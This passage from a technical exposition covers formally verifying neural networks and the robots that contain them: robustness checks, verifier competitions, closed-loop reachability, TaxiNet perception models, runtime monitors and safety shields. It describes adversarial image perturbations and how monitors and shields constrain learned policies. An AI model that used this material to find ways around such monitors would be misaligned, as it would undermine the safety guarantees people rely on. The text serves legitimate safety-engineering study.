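The knowledge operator describes an observer who remembers everything they have seen, counts the steps exactly, knows the complete model of the system and draws every conclusion that follows. Suppose a care robot has 40 possible reasons for refusing a request and flashes a different pattern of lights for each. It passes the check because this ideal observer can tell the reasons apart, but an actual resident would see the lights flashing and not know why the robot refused.

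Experiments with users support part of the approach. In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson showed some people a small robot together with a live display of its decision-making. These people described what the robot was doing more accurately than people who saw only the robot. Information that rules out wrong accounts of a robot's behaviour can evidently help real people as well as ideal ones.

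How the robot presents that information also matters, but the logic does not model this. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), Das, Banerjee and Chernova gave non-experts different explanations of why a household robot had failed to pick something up. The explanations that best helped them identify the fault and its remedy described the circumstances of the failure and the robot's earlier actions. An ideal observer who had watched the robot would learn nothing from being told its earlier actions.

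The definition of a cause may not match what people find natural, either. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2023) asked people to change images that a classifier had mislabelled so that it would label them correctly. People made larger changes than necessary, turning each image into a more typical example of the right category. The study concerned images, not robots, but it suggests that "you should have asked before 9:10" could be a better answer than a complete list of minimal changes.

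A known cause can also be unacceptable. Finkbeiner and Siber's main example is a hiring system in which a recruiter looks for a particular profession and a particular gender. If applicants can see these preferences after each decision, the system satisfies the internal requirement, because a rejected woman knows that she would have got the job as a man. This usefully exposes the discrimination but gives her nothing she can act on. Finkbeiner and Siber let the measure of which alternatives are close differ for each person, so a designer can exclude alternatives that change someone's gender. The requirement would then fail whenever gender was the real obstacle.

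Engineers could also make the check more realistic by limiting the model's list of what each person can observe to signals that people noticed and understood in trials. The list would then exclude the flashing lights, so the robot would fail the check, but it could keep a spoken sentence that most residents understood. This would not correct for forgetting or faulty reasoning, and the trials would have to include people like the residents. For a robot such as ALMI, that means people with cognitive impairments, whose memory is often least like the one the logic assumes.

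## Why neural networks resist model checking

ALMI would need a neural network to detect whether somebody on the floor has answered it, and every check described so far takes that network's output as given. The network is hard to verify because engineers must define what it should compute and then cover all its possible inputs. It looks easier to verify than the rest of the robot because it is a simple program without deadlocks or shared variables, and an engineer can print out every number in it. The network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

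### Nobody can define a pedestrian

A specification for the hospital cart can use the fact "person ahead", but a specification for the cart's camera software would have to define that fact in terms of pixels, and nobody knows how. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes human perception as a function f from images to labels, and the network as a function that approximates f from a finite set of labelled examples. Ideally the two functions would be equal, but there is no formula for f. If there were, engineers could program it directly instead of training a network.

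The traditional substitute is risk, the probability that the network mislabels an image drawn from some distribution. Engineers can estimate risk by testing, but it is an average, so a network with very low risk can still mislabel a particular image from the car's camera.

The problem comes from the concept a network learns, so some networks don't have it. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, take five numbers describing the aircraft's situation as input. These numbers have a physical meaning, so engineers can write ordinary properties about them. One property forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

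### Local robustness

For images, researchers settled on a property that avoids defining the label. Local robustness requires that the label stay the same near a given input x:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x).

Here ‖x′ − x‖ measures the difference between the two images, often as the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The property matters because networks can misclassify slightly altered images. Huang and Kwiatkowska's team altered an image of a stop sign so slightly that it still looked like a stop sign, but a traffic-sign network labelled it a 30 speed limit. The same network labelled an altered 80 sign as 30 with a confidence of 0.99.

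Local robustness doesn't show that a network's labels are right. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust. The property also concerns only one image and its neighbours, and a robot's camera will almost never take that exact photograph again. Engineers therefore check many test images and report certified accuracy, the share that the network labels correctly and is proved robust on. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for networks trained to make such proofs easier. On small photographs in ten classes, one network labelled 83.5% correctly, with a certified accuracy of 66.0% for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 reached only 57.2% and 35.5%, so the added robustness reduced accuracy, which a robot also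 needs.

Choosing ε is also difficult. The label has to change somewhere between a photograph of a pedestrian and one of an empty road, so no useful network can be robust around every image. A large ε includes images that people would label differently, while a small one excludes most of the changes that a real camera encounters. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, requires the label to stay the same when the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates 0.00025 degrees. Even then, the specification gives each pixel its own range, so a counterexample may combine pixel values that no camera position would produce.

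### Too many inputs to search

Suppose the engineer accepts local robustness as the specification. The search itself is still difficult, even for a network with a single input x between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x).

The network's output is the distance between its input x and 0.5, and x can take infinitely many values. A clock also has infinitely many values, but UPPAAL can group them because its models only compare clocks with fixed numbers. The values of x can't be grouped this way because a network's output can change with every change in its input.

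Testing selected values can miss failures because the function bends. For example, the property y ≥ 0.1 holds at x = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but fails between 0.4 and 0.6. This network has one bend, while a large network has one for each of its many thousands of ReLUs. Huang listed such pockets of failure among the main challenges in the 2017 talk that separated dependability from human values.

The number of possible inputs also makes neural networks hard to check. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The number of possible images is therefore finite, but very large. Even if each value in a given image can only stay the same or change by one, there are 3³⁰⁷² images to check, which is more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵. Hidden layers can be larger than the input. In one of the networks that Huang and Kwiatkowska's team checked, the images had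 784 pixels and the first layer had 21,632 neurons.

In an ordinary model, an engineer can usually guess from the variables' names which states an abstraction can merge. The 21,632 values in that layer have no names, so an engineer can read all of them and still not know which represent the edge of a sign and which the tool could safely ignore.

### Searching layer by layer

DLV, the tool that Huang and colleagues built, uses a finite search to check the infinite region around an image. It moves away from the original in steps, each of which raises or lowers some of the values in a layer by a fixed amount. It tries different sequences of steps, following each until it leaves the region, and treats any change of label along the way as a counterexample.

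*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) says DLV is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists. However, an exhaustive search proves there is none only if its steps are minimal, meaning that comparing the labels at the two ends of a step is enough to detect any change of label within it. Otherwise, a step can jump over a pocket of inputs with a different label, as steps of one third did in the example above.

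Testing selected points can miss a change of label between them, as the DLV team's own demonstration shows. The team trained a network with two inputs to separate points above a curve from points below it, and checked a square extending one unit in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11). DLV tested the centre and eight points around it. All nine had the same label, so the network passed, although the label does change inside the square. DLV then moved to the first hidden layer, took finer steps in two of the 20 neurons, and found a point with the other label.

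When pixel values are whole numbers, steps of one unit are minimal because no image lies between them, but there are far too many to try. In hidden layers, computing minimal steps is impractical. DLV therefore uses steps that are only approximately finer from one layer to the next, and changes only the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average. On VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it reported one street sign safe after considering 20,000 of the 3,211,264 neurons in a layer, or 0.6%. On another sign, it found a change that caused the network to classify the image as a "bird house". DLV was a good way to find faults in large networks, but a "safe" result from such a run is much weaker than a proof.

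### Splitting into linear cases

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, does not sample points. It uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear once one knows which ReLUs are active (their input is positive) and which are not. Take the property y ≤ 0.5 for the small network. As in LTL checking, the tool looks for a violation, here y > 0.5:

- If x ≥ 0.5, only the first ReLU can be active, so y = x − 0.5. A violation needs x > 1.
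- If x ≤ 0.5, only the second can be active, so y = 0.5 − x. A violation needs x < 0.

Both are impossible, so the property holds for all the infinitely many values of x.

Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with n ReLUs may have 2ⁿ. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how Reluplex handles them. Reluplex expresses the network and the property as one logical formula, then combines a satisfiability solver with a solver for linear constraints that also handles ReLUs. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. Until shortly before then, tools based on such solvers had handled only networks of fewer than ten neurons.

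Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect every method to take exponential time on some networks. Verification is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input stands for a Boolean variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For inputs between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of the first kind of term over all clauses and the second over all variables can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking whether this sum is always positive would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The 2026 competition uses networks of this kind to test verifiers because the networks' designers know the right answers in advance.

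The main demonstration of Reluplex used the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) cases. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, making 186 checks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some checks did not finish. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each, and found that the property held in 139 and failed in 47. One of these tools, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 checks, not counting its start-up time.

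### Bounds and branching

Most of that progress came from bound propagation. Instead of solving the constraints exactly, the tool computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer, that is certain to contain all its possible values. For the small network, the simplest version uses intervals:

| Range of x | ReLU(x − 0.5) | ReLU(0.5 − x) | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | at most 1 |
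| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | at most 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | at most 0.5 |

The first bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 0.5. The two ReLUs can never both be 0.5, but the intervals don't record that both ReLUs depend on the same x. Splitting the range at 0.5 solves this, and the last two rows together prove the property.

The leading tools bound each ReLU with straight lines instead of intervals. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) is never above the line 0.5z + 0.25. This gives the two neurons upper bounds of 0.5x and 0.5 − 0.5x. The x cancels when they are added, so y ≤ 0.5 follows without any splitting. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions accumulate, so the tool also has to split the range of an input, or separate the active and inactive cases of a ReLU, and compute new bounds for each part. It discards the parts where the bounds prove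 the property and keeps splitting the rest.

Loose bounds can make a proof fail but cannot hide a violation, much like an abstraction that adds behaviours. They also take little computation, and a graphics processor can handle many parts at once. Branching still matters a great deal. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds without branching, completed 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu checks.

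Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more ReLUs that may be either active or inactive in the input region being checked. Verifiers then need more work to prove the same property.

### What the best tools could verify in 2026

The neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, is the best available measure of the state of the art. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 checks on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching and completed 3,164 checks, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two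 months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The winner's results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ten rules about turn advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | same label after small pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
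| VGG16 | 138 million | same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same label after pixel changes of up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | same label after pixel changes of 1 to 15 steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The winner's overall rate of 94% makes the field look somewhat better than it is. Almost a third of the checks concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and the winner completed all of them. Without those checks, its rate is 91%. Tool developers also propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count, so neither figure predicts how a verifier would do on a network taken from a robot.

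A neural network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to check. The winner completed every check on VGG16, though some of those checks allow only a few pixels to change. It left 77 of 200 checks undecided on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. A transformer multiplies values that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products badly. The benchmark's designers had already simplified these transformers to two or three layers, and the simplified networks label only about 60% of images correctly.

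The traffic-sign results are the most sobering for driverless cars. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the winning tool found counterexamples for 36. The sample is small, with three images for each of three networks, and the largest changes to the images may be more than any classifier could withstand.

### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. The totals include missing counterexamples, so they overstate how often tools were wrong about the property itself.

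A false proof is worse than a bad counterexample, which wastes an engineer's time, because it could end up in a robot's assurance case. It is also harder to detect. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, for example, ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. The designers of that benchmark had removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed. ACT gave incorrect answers on two other benchmarks, so its perfect score on this one deserves little weight until somebody confirms it.

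One partial remedy is a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, and it exposed the winner's only error. Another is proofs that a separate program can check, which the organisers hope eventually to require. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but a robot's processor rounds numbers, which can change the result when an output is very close to the boundary between two labels.

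### The distance to real robots

These tools cannot handle most of the networks in current robots. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards deep networks that choose a robot's actions, including general-purpose models that can control it in many tasks. OpenVLA, a robot model released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG16. It is built from transformers and is roughly 90,000 times larger than those in the competition. Computing power alone is unlikely to close this gap, since the number of cases can grow exponentially. There is also no agreed property to check, because a model that turns a picture and a spoken request into arm movements has no single label to keep constant.

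Robotics researchers seem to have applied formal methods mostly to components that do not use machine learning. Of the 181 papers that Azaiez and colleagues surveyed, 31 (17%) applied a formal method to a learned component. The yearly number has been rising since 2018, but was still no more than six in 2024. Machine learning has no central role in eight of the eleven case studies in the June 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues. The other three are the pipe-following underwater vehicle, a firefighting drone and a robot that inspects nuclear sites, where the industry's requirements restrict the use of machine learning. Engineers have verified the underwater vehicle's sonar networks. The drone relies on learned vision to find the fire, and the report lists assurance of its sensing as an open problem.

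## Verifying a whole robot that contains a neural network

A proof that the firefighting drone's vision network is locally robust would not show that the drone is safe, because a robust network can be consistently wrong. Even a robot with perfect vision can crash if its controller brakes too late. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, lists perception as one of five functions that make a system autonomous, along with building a model of the surroundings, managing goals, planning and self-adaptation.

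A robot can also be safe even if its network makes mistakes. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the car detected the other vehicle more often, but only up to a detection rate of about 75%. Even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short.

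Longer gaps in detection are much more dangerous. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from a car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, and the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. The vehicle had reappeared before these crashes, but the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. A controller that remembered the vehicle for a second might have prevented some of the crashes without any change to the network.

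Whether an error matters therefore depends on the closed loop, in which the robot senses, decides and acts, and its action changes what it senses next. Researchers check this loop in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they need to know about the network.

### Computing every state the robot can reach

The most direct method analyses the network and the robot's physics together. It suits networks that choose commands from a few numbers, such as position and speed. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe one time step of such a system as

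next x = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ.

Here x is the state, F describes how it changes without any command, u(x) is the network's command and B is the effect of that command. The disturbance ε can take any value within given limits, and δ is the length of the step. The tool starts from a set of states and computes the set of states the robot can reach after each step. The robot is safe if none of these sets contains an unsafe state and every trajectory reaches the goal in time.

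Computing the sets exactly is usually impossible, so the tool computes larger sets that are certain to contain them. Each step starts from the previous enlarged set, so the excess can grow. Suppose the hospital cart is x metres from the middle of a corridor, and its steering network computes

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x),

which always equals −x. With a step of half a second and no disturbance, the next position is x + 0.5u = 0.5x, so the cart halves its distance from the middle at every step. Now suppose the tool analyses the network separately. If x is between −1 and 1, it finds that u is also between −1 and 1, and concludes that the next position is between −1.5 and 1.5. It has lost the information that the cart always steers back towards the middle.

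| Steps | Greatest real distance from the middle (m) | Greatest computed distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

If the walls are 2 m from the middle, the tool can no longer rule out a collision after two steps, so it returns "unknown". Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that this answer gives no information about safety, because a tool may return it for a dangerous robot or for a safe one whose computed sets are too large.

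Better tools keep track of how the command depends on the state. Xie and Alanwar also approximate curved functions with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit a whole set of inputs at once. Most tools use Taylor polynomials, which are very accurate near one point but can be useless across a wide set. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) with x between −1 and 1, the Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree is 1.3 times as wide. In closed loops, using Chebyshev polynomials changed some verdicts from "unknown" to "proven".

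Akinwande and colleagues built CLIPPER, a tool that joins copies of the network and the physics for every time step into one large graph. It bounds the whole graph with straight lines, as the leading network verifiers do. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem by a neuron's two cases or by the range of a state variable. CLIPPER solved an aircraft benchmark with 12 state variables, among the largest systems in the 2025 ARCH-COMP, the annual competition for such tools. Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle, because current tools cannot handle the network sizes and the physics of practical applications.

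A successful check proves that the model stays safe for a fixed number of steps. The proof applies to the real robot only if the equations describe its motion accurately, disturbances stay within their limits and the network receives the true state. Many proofs cover only the moments when the controller acts, and Xie and Alanwar explain that covering the motion in between requires additional bounds. Recomputing the reachable sets from fresh measurements during the mission can limit their growth. According to Farrell and colleagues, engineers used reachability analysis online in this way to account for uncertain surroundings in the pipe-following underwater vehicle.

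### Replacing the camera and the network with their error rates

Reachability analysis does not work when the network's input is a camera image, because the tool would need a formula for every picture the camera might take in each state. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by replacing the camera and the network in the model with their measured error rates.

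Their example is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a neural network with 24 layers, uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

The team divided positions into five ranges and headings into three, then counted how often TaxiNet chose each range on 11,108 labelled images. These are the results for heading:

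| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet chose the correct heading range for 70% of the images and the correct position range for 62%. In the model, the aircraft has a true position and heading, and TaxiNet's estimates of them are drawn at random according to the measured rates. Because the controller follows fixed rules, the model is a Markov chain, which PRISM can check.

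The published rates show how a failure can build up. An aircraft on the centre line and heading straight should continue straight, but with probability 0.27 it turns right, mostly because TaxiNet mistakes a straight heading for a left one. It is then to the right of the line and heading right, and another right turn would exceed the permitted angle. The errors that cause this second turn have a probability of about 0.037, so the aircraft turns too far within its first two decisions with probability 0.27 × 0.037 ≈ 0.01.

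PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to analyse a model covering 30 steps. The size of TaxiNet doesn't affect the analysis, because the model contains only the possible estimates and their probabilities. This is the method's main advantage over reachability analysis. The number of states in the rest of the model does limit the method, and statistical calculations sometimes do too. When the team tried to calculate confidence intervals for the failure probability, the tool could not go beyond four steps in two hours.

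Measured detection rates are only estimates, so their statistical uncertainty matters. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied a car that brakes when the image-recognition network YOLO11 detects an obstacle. They collected 181,000 detection results in a driving simulator and grouped them by distance. For each group, they computed a confidence interval for the detection rate and widened it to allow for variation in the rate within that group. They then used these intervals in an interval Markov decision process to compute the worst and best probabilities of stopping in time.

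They compared these predictions with 500 separate simulated runs, in which the car started 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and crashed 330 times. Predictions from models that used the measured rates directly never included the true probability of safety, however wide the distance ranges were, while those from models with widened intervals always did. Widening the intervals thus made the assessment reliable, though its guarantee still rests on assumptions about the data. The confidence intervals are calculated as if the 181,000 results were independent, but these came from only 500 drives, and successive images from one drive are very similar.

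### When errors come together

The same similarity causes trouble in the model itself. Suppose a robot's camera misses a person in 2% of frames, and three misses in a row cause a collision. The chance that any particular three frames all miss the person depends on how the errors are related:

| Relation between errors | Probability of three misses |
|---|---|
| independent | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008 |
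| each miss makes the next one 90% likely | 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0162 |
| fully correlated (all three miss or none does) | 0.02 |

In a million encounters, independent errors would cause 8 collisions, while fully correlated errors would cause 20,000. A test on separate images would give a 2% error rate in every case, so testing more of them cannot show how correlated the errors are. Engineers need sequences of images from real drives to measure that.

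Whether errors can reasonably be treated as independent depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) considers a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle and turns left in front of it. The errors can be treated as independent if rain causes them, because the drops interfere differently with each frame, but not if the cause is the vehicle's reflective surface, which is the same in every frame. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a false object that a tracking program reported about 25 m ahead of a car for 19 seconds, or 39 frames. Even if every frame had an independent 50% chance of containing a false object, the probability of 39 in a row would be about two in a trillion.

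Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their TaxiNet analysis assumes independent images from a distribution that does not change. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, examined this assumption by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The team then calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centre line during two periods of 20 steps, for an aircraft that is at least 90% likely to start centred and straight:

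| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| all images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model chooses the lighting at random again at every step, so it can change from bright to dark and back between consecutive images. The failure probability it gives is ten times too high for a bright day and not much more than half the real figure for a dark one. An airport that relied on it might ban the aircraft on bright days, when it is fairly reliable, and allow it on dark days, when it fails more often than not.

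Making the lighting part of the model's state solves this particular problem. Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for conditions that change in an unknown order. If each period fails with probability at most ε and leaves the next one equally safe, then the probability of any failure in k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. But engineers can separate only the conditions they have thought of, and a worn line or a wet surface could still cause a long run of errors within the bright images.

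The same concern applies to a safeguard in the original study. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. It accepted 82% of the images, and accuracy on these rose to 76% for heading and 66% for position. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it stops after several rejections in a row. If the pictures were independent, the probability of three rejections in a row would be 0.179³, or about 0.6%. But if one picture of a dark taxiway is rejected, the chance that the next one is also rejected is probably much higher than 17.9%.

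A robot may also go somewhere its designers did not collect data. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, compare new data with the ranges in the original model and calculate how likely it is that the model still applies. They tried this on a small simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill and estimates its position from images. The guarantee combines the probability that the model fits the new site with the probability that the robot is safe if it does. For example, if the first is 0.8 and the second is at least 0.95, the overall probability of safety is at least 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. This guarantee is weaker than the original 0.95 because it accounts for the chance that the model does not fit the new site.

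### The weakest assumption that keeps the robot safe

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) takes a third approach. It allows TaxiNet to return any estimate at any time and computes which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe, without using error rates. The result is the weakest assumption, which rules out only what could lead to a failure. If perception satisfies this assumption, the rest of the system guarantees safety.

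The team first checked the controller with perfect perception and found no errors. Then the tool searched for every way in which wrong estimates could lead the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far, and removed them. Many errors turned out to be harmless. If the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right, it has to turn left. The controller does so for three different estimates:

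- right of the line, heading right (the truth)
- right of the line, heading straight
- on the line, heading right

TaxiNet can confuse these three without any effect on the aircraft. This gives engineers a more useful requirement for testing and training than "always be correct".

The assumption can also serve as a runtime monitor that stops the aircraft before the controller acts on a dangerous estimate. In the simplest model, with three positions and three headings, the monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. In the largest model, TaxiNet has 303 possible outputs, the controller and aircraft have 92,709 states, and the monitor has 301. The tool computed this monitor in 82 seconds. As before, the network could be any size.

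The monitor can recognise a dangerous estimate, even though the estimates are its only information, because each steering command in the model has exactly one result. The starting position and the commands since then determine where the aircraft is, so each state of the monitor corresponds to one safe combination of position and heading. On a real taxiway, wind or a slipping tyre would gradually make the calculated position wrong. The guarantee holds without any assumption about TaxiNet's accuracy, but it requires a very accurate model of how the aircraft moves. A second sensor that measured the true position would relax this requirement.

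The drawback of the guarantee is that the aircraft sometimes stops. Using TaxiNet's measured error rates, PRISM calculated that the probability of the monitor intervening approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. For example, if the monitor had a 1% chance of intervening at each step, it would intervene within 100 steps with probability 0.63. Stopping on a taxiway may be safe, but an airport could not use an aircraft that did so on most journeys.

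### Putting a shield around a learned policy

Păsăreanu and colleagues contrast their monitor with a shield, which checks the robot's actions instead of its perception. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for robots that learn by trial and error. The learned policy proposes actions, and the shield replaces any that could make a violation unavoidable.

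To build a shield, a tool must compute the set of states from which the robot can always stay safe. Sifakis describes essentially this computation for plans. The tool searches for a part of the state graph that contains no bad states and that the robot cannot be forced out of by an uncontrollable event. In every state of that part, the robot must also have at least one action that keeps it inside.

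Suppose that at each step the hospital cart can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it the same, and then moves as many cells as its new speed. Its speed is 2, and four free cells separate it from a wall. If the policy proposes speeding up, the cart would move three cells, leaving one free. Even if it braked in the next step, it would move two more cells and hit the wall. The shield therefore blocks this action and allows the cart only to keep its speed or brake. If the obstacle is instead a person who might step one cell closer at each step, keeping the speed is also unsafe, and the cart has to brake.

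The shield guarantees that the cart never moves into the obstacle, however badly the policy behaves, so the policy can be a network of any size, even one with billions of parameters. The difficult part is working out which states are safe in the model of the surroundings. Sifakis explains that one cannot compute all the answers in advance for complex or infinite surroundings, but that looking a limited number of steps ahead may be enough for simple safety goals.

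A shield depends on perception as much as the policy does. If the network that measures the distance misses the person, the shield will allow the cart to speed up. Shields therefore complement the error-rate models. A shield also guarantees only safety properties, so a bad policy might propose one blocked action after another and never deliver the medicine.

### Robots controlled by language models

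A growing number of robots use large general-purpose networks. Some use a language model to turn a spoken request into a plan, which separate software carries out. Others use a vision-language-action model to convert images and words directly into movements. Manganaris and colleagues describe learned policies in general as hard to interpret, unreliable in unfamiliar situations and vulnerable to manipulated inputs.

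A written plan is the easiest part to verify because it consists of discrete, named steps. If the plan for the hospital cart is "fetch the medicine, take the lift, enter room 12", a model checker can determine whether the cart ever enters a room without announcing itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) turned a language model's driving instructions into automata and checked them against formal specifications. Training the model to prefer instructions that satisfied more specifications raised the share satisfied from 60% to 90%. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) instead expresses safety constraints in temporal logic and blocks any plan step that would break them, much like a shield.

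These checks assume that the names in the plan match the world. "Enter room 12" may pass every check even if the robot confuses room 12 with room 21, or knocks over a drip stand on the way in. A vision-language-action model usually has no plan to check, since it outputs a stream of arm and wheel movements. Shields and error-rate models can still apply because they don't depend on the network's size, but they need a model of what the robot's movements do and a list of relevant facts, and nobody has a complete list for a robot that accepts any household request.

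Reachability analysis is currently infeasible for vision-language-action models because they are vastly larger than the small controller networks that have been verified, and they receive images and text rather than a few exact numbers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to powerful AI systems in general. It requires a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof people can audit. These correspond closely to the system model, the specification and the model checker. The proposal is far more ambitious, because the world model might have to cover an economy or an epidemic instead of a taxiway.

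In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that the most serious threats involve systems, such as human biology, that are too complex to model well enough for a proof. Even with the right equations, a proof about a physical system needs detailed, up-to-date measurements of the system's starting conditions. For instance, a proof about a machine stops applying if somebody tampers with the machine, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

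Supporters of the approach reply that a world model can allow for a range of outcomes where knowledge is incomplete, and the verifier can then prove a bound on the probability of harm. Engineers can restrict each system to a narrow task with its own model, and switch to a simple backup controller if observations contradict that model. AI systems could also help experts write and check the models.

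The TaxiNet studies give both sides some support. Engineers built a useful model without understanding the network, and using ranges instead of exact probabilities made the braking model's predictions reliable. But the original TaxiNet model left out lighting, a single obvious factor that changes the probability of failure from 0.030 to 0.551. A wider range of outcomes protects against this omission only if it includes what happens in darkness, and a range wide enough to cover every possible omission would usually make the result too vague to use. Switching to a backup controller is a good solution for a vehicle that can stop, but a less convincing one for harms that become visible only after they are irreversible.

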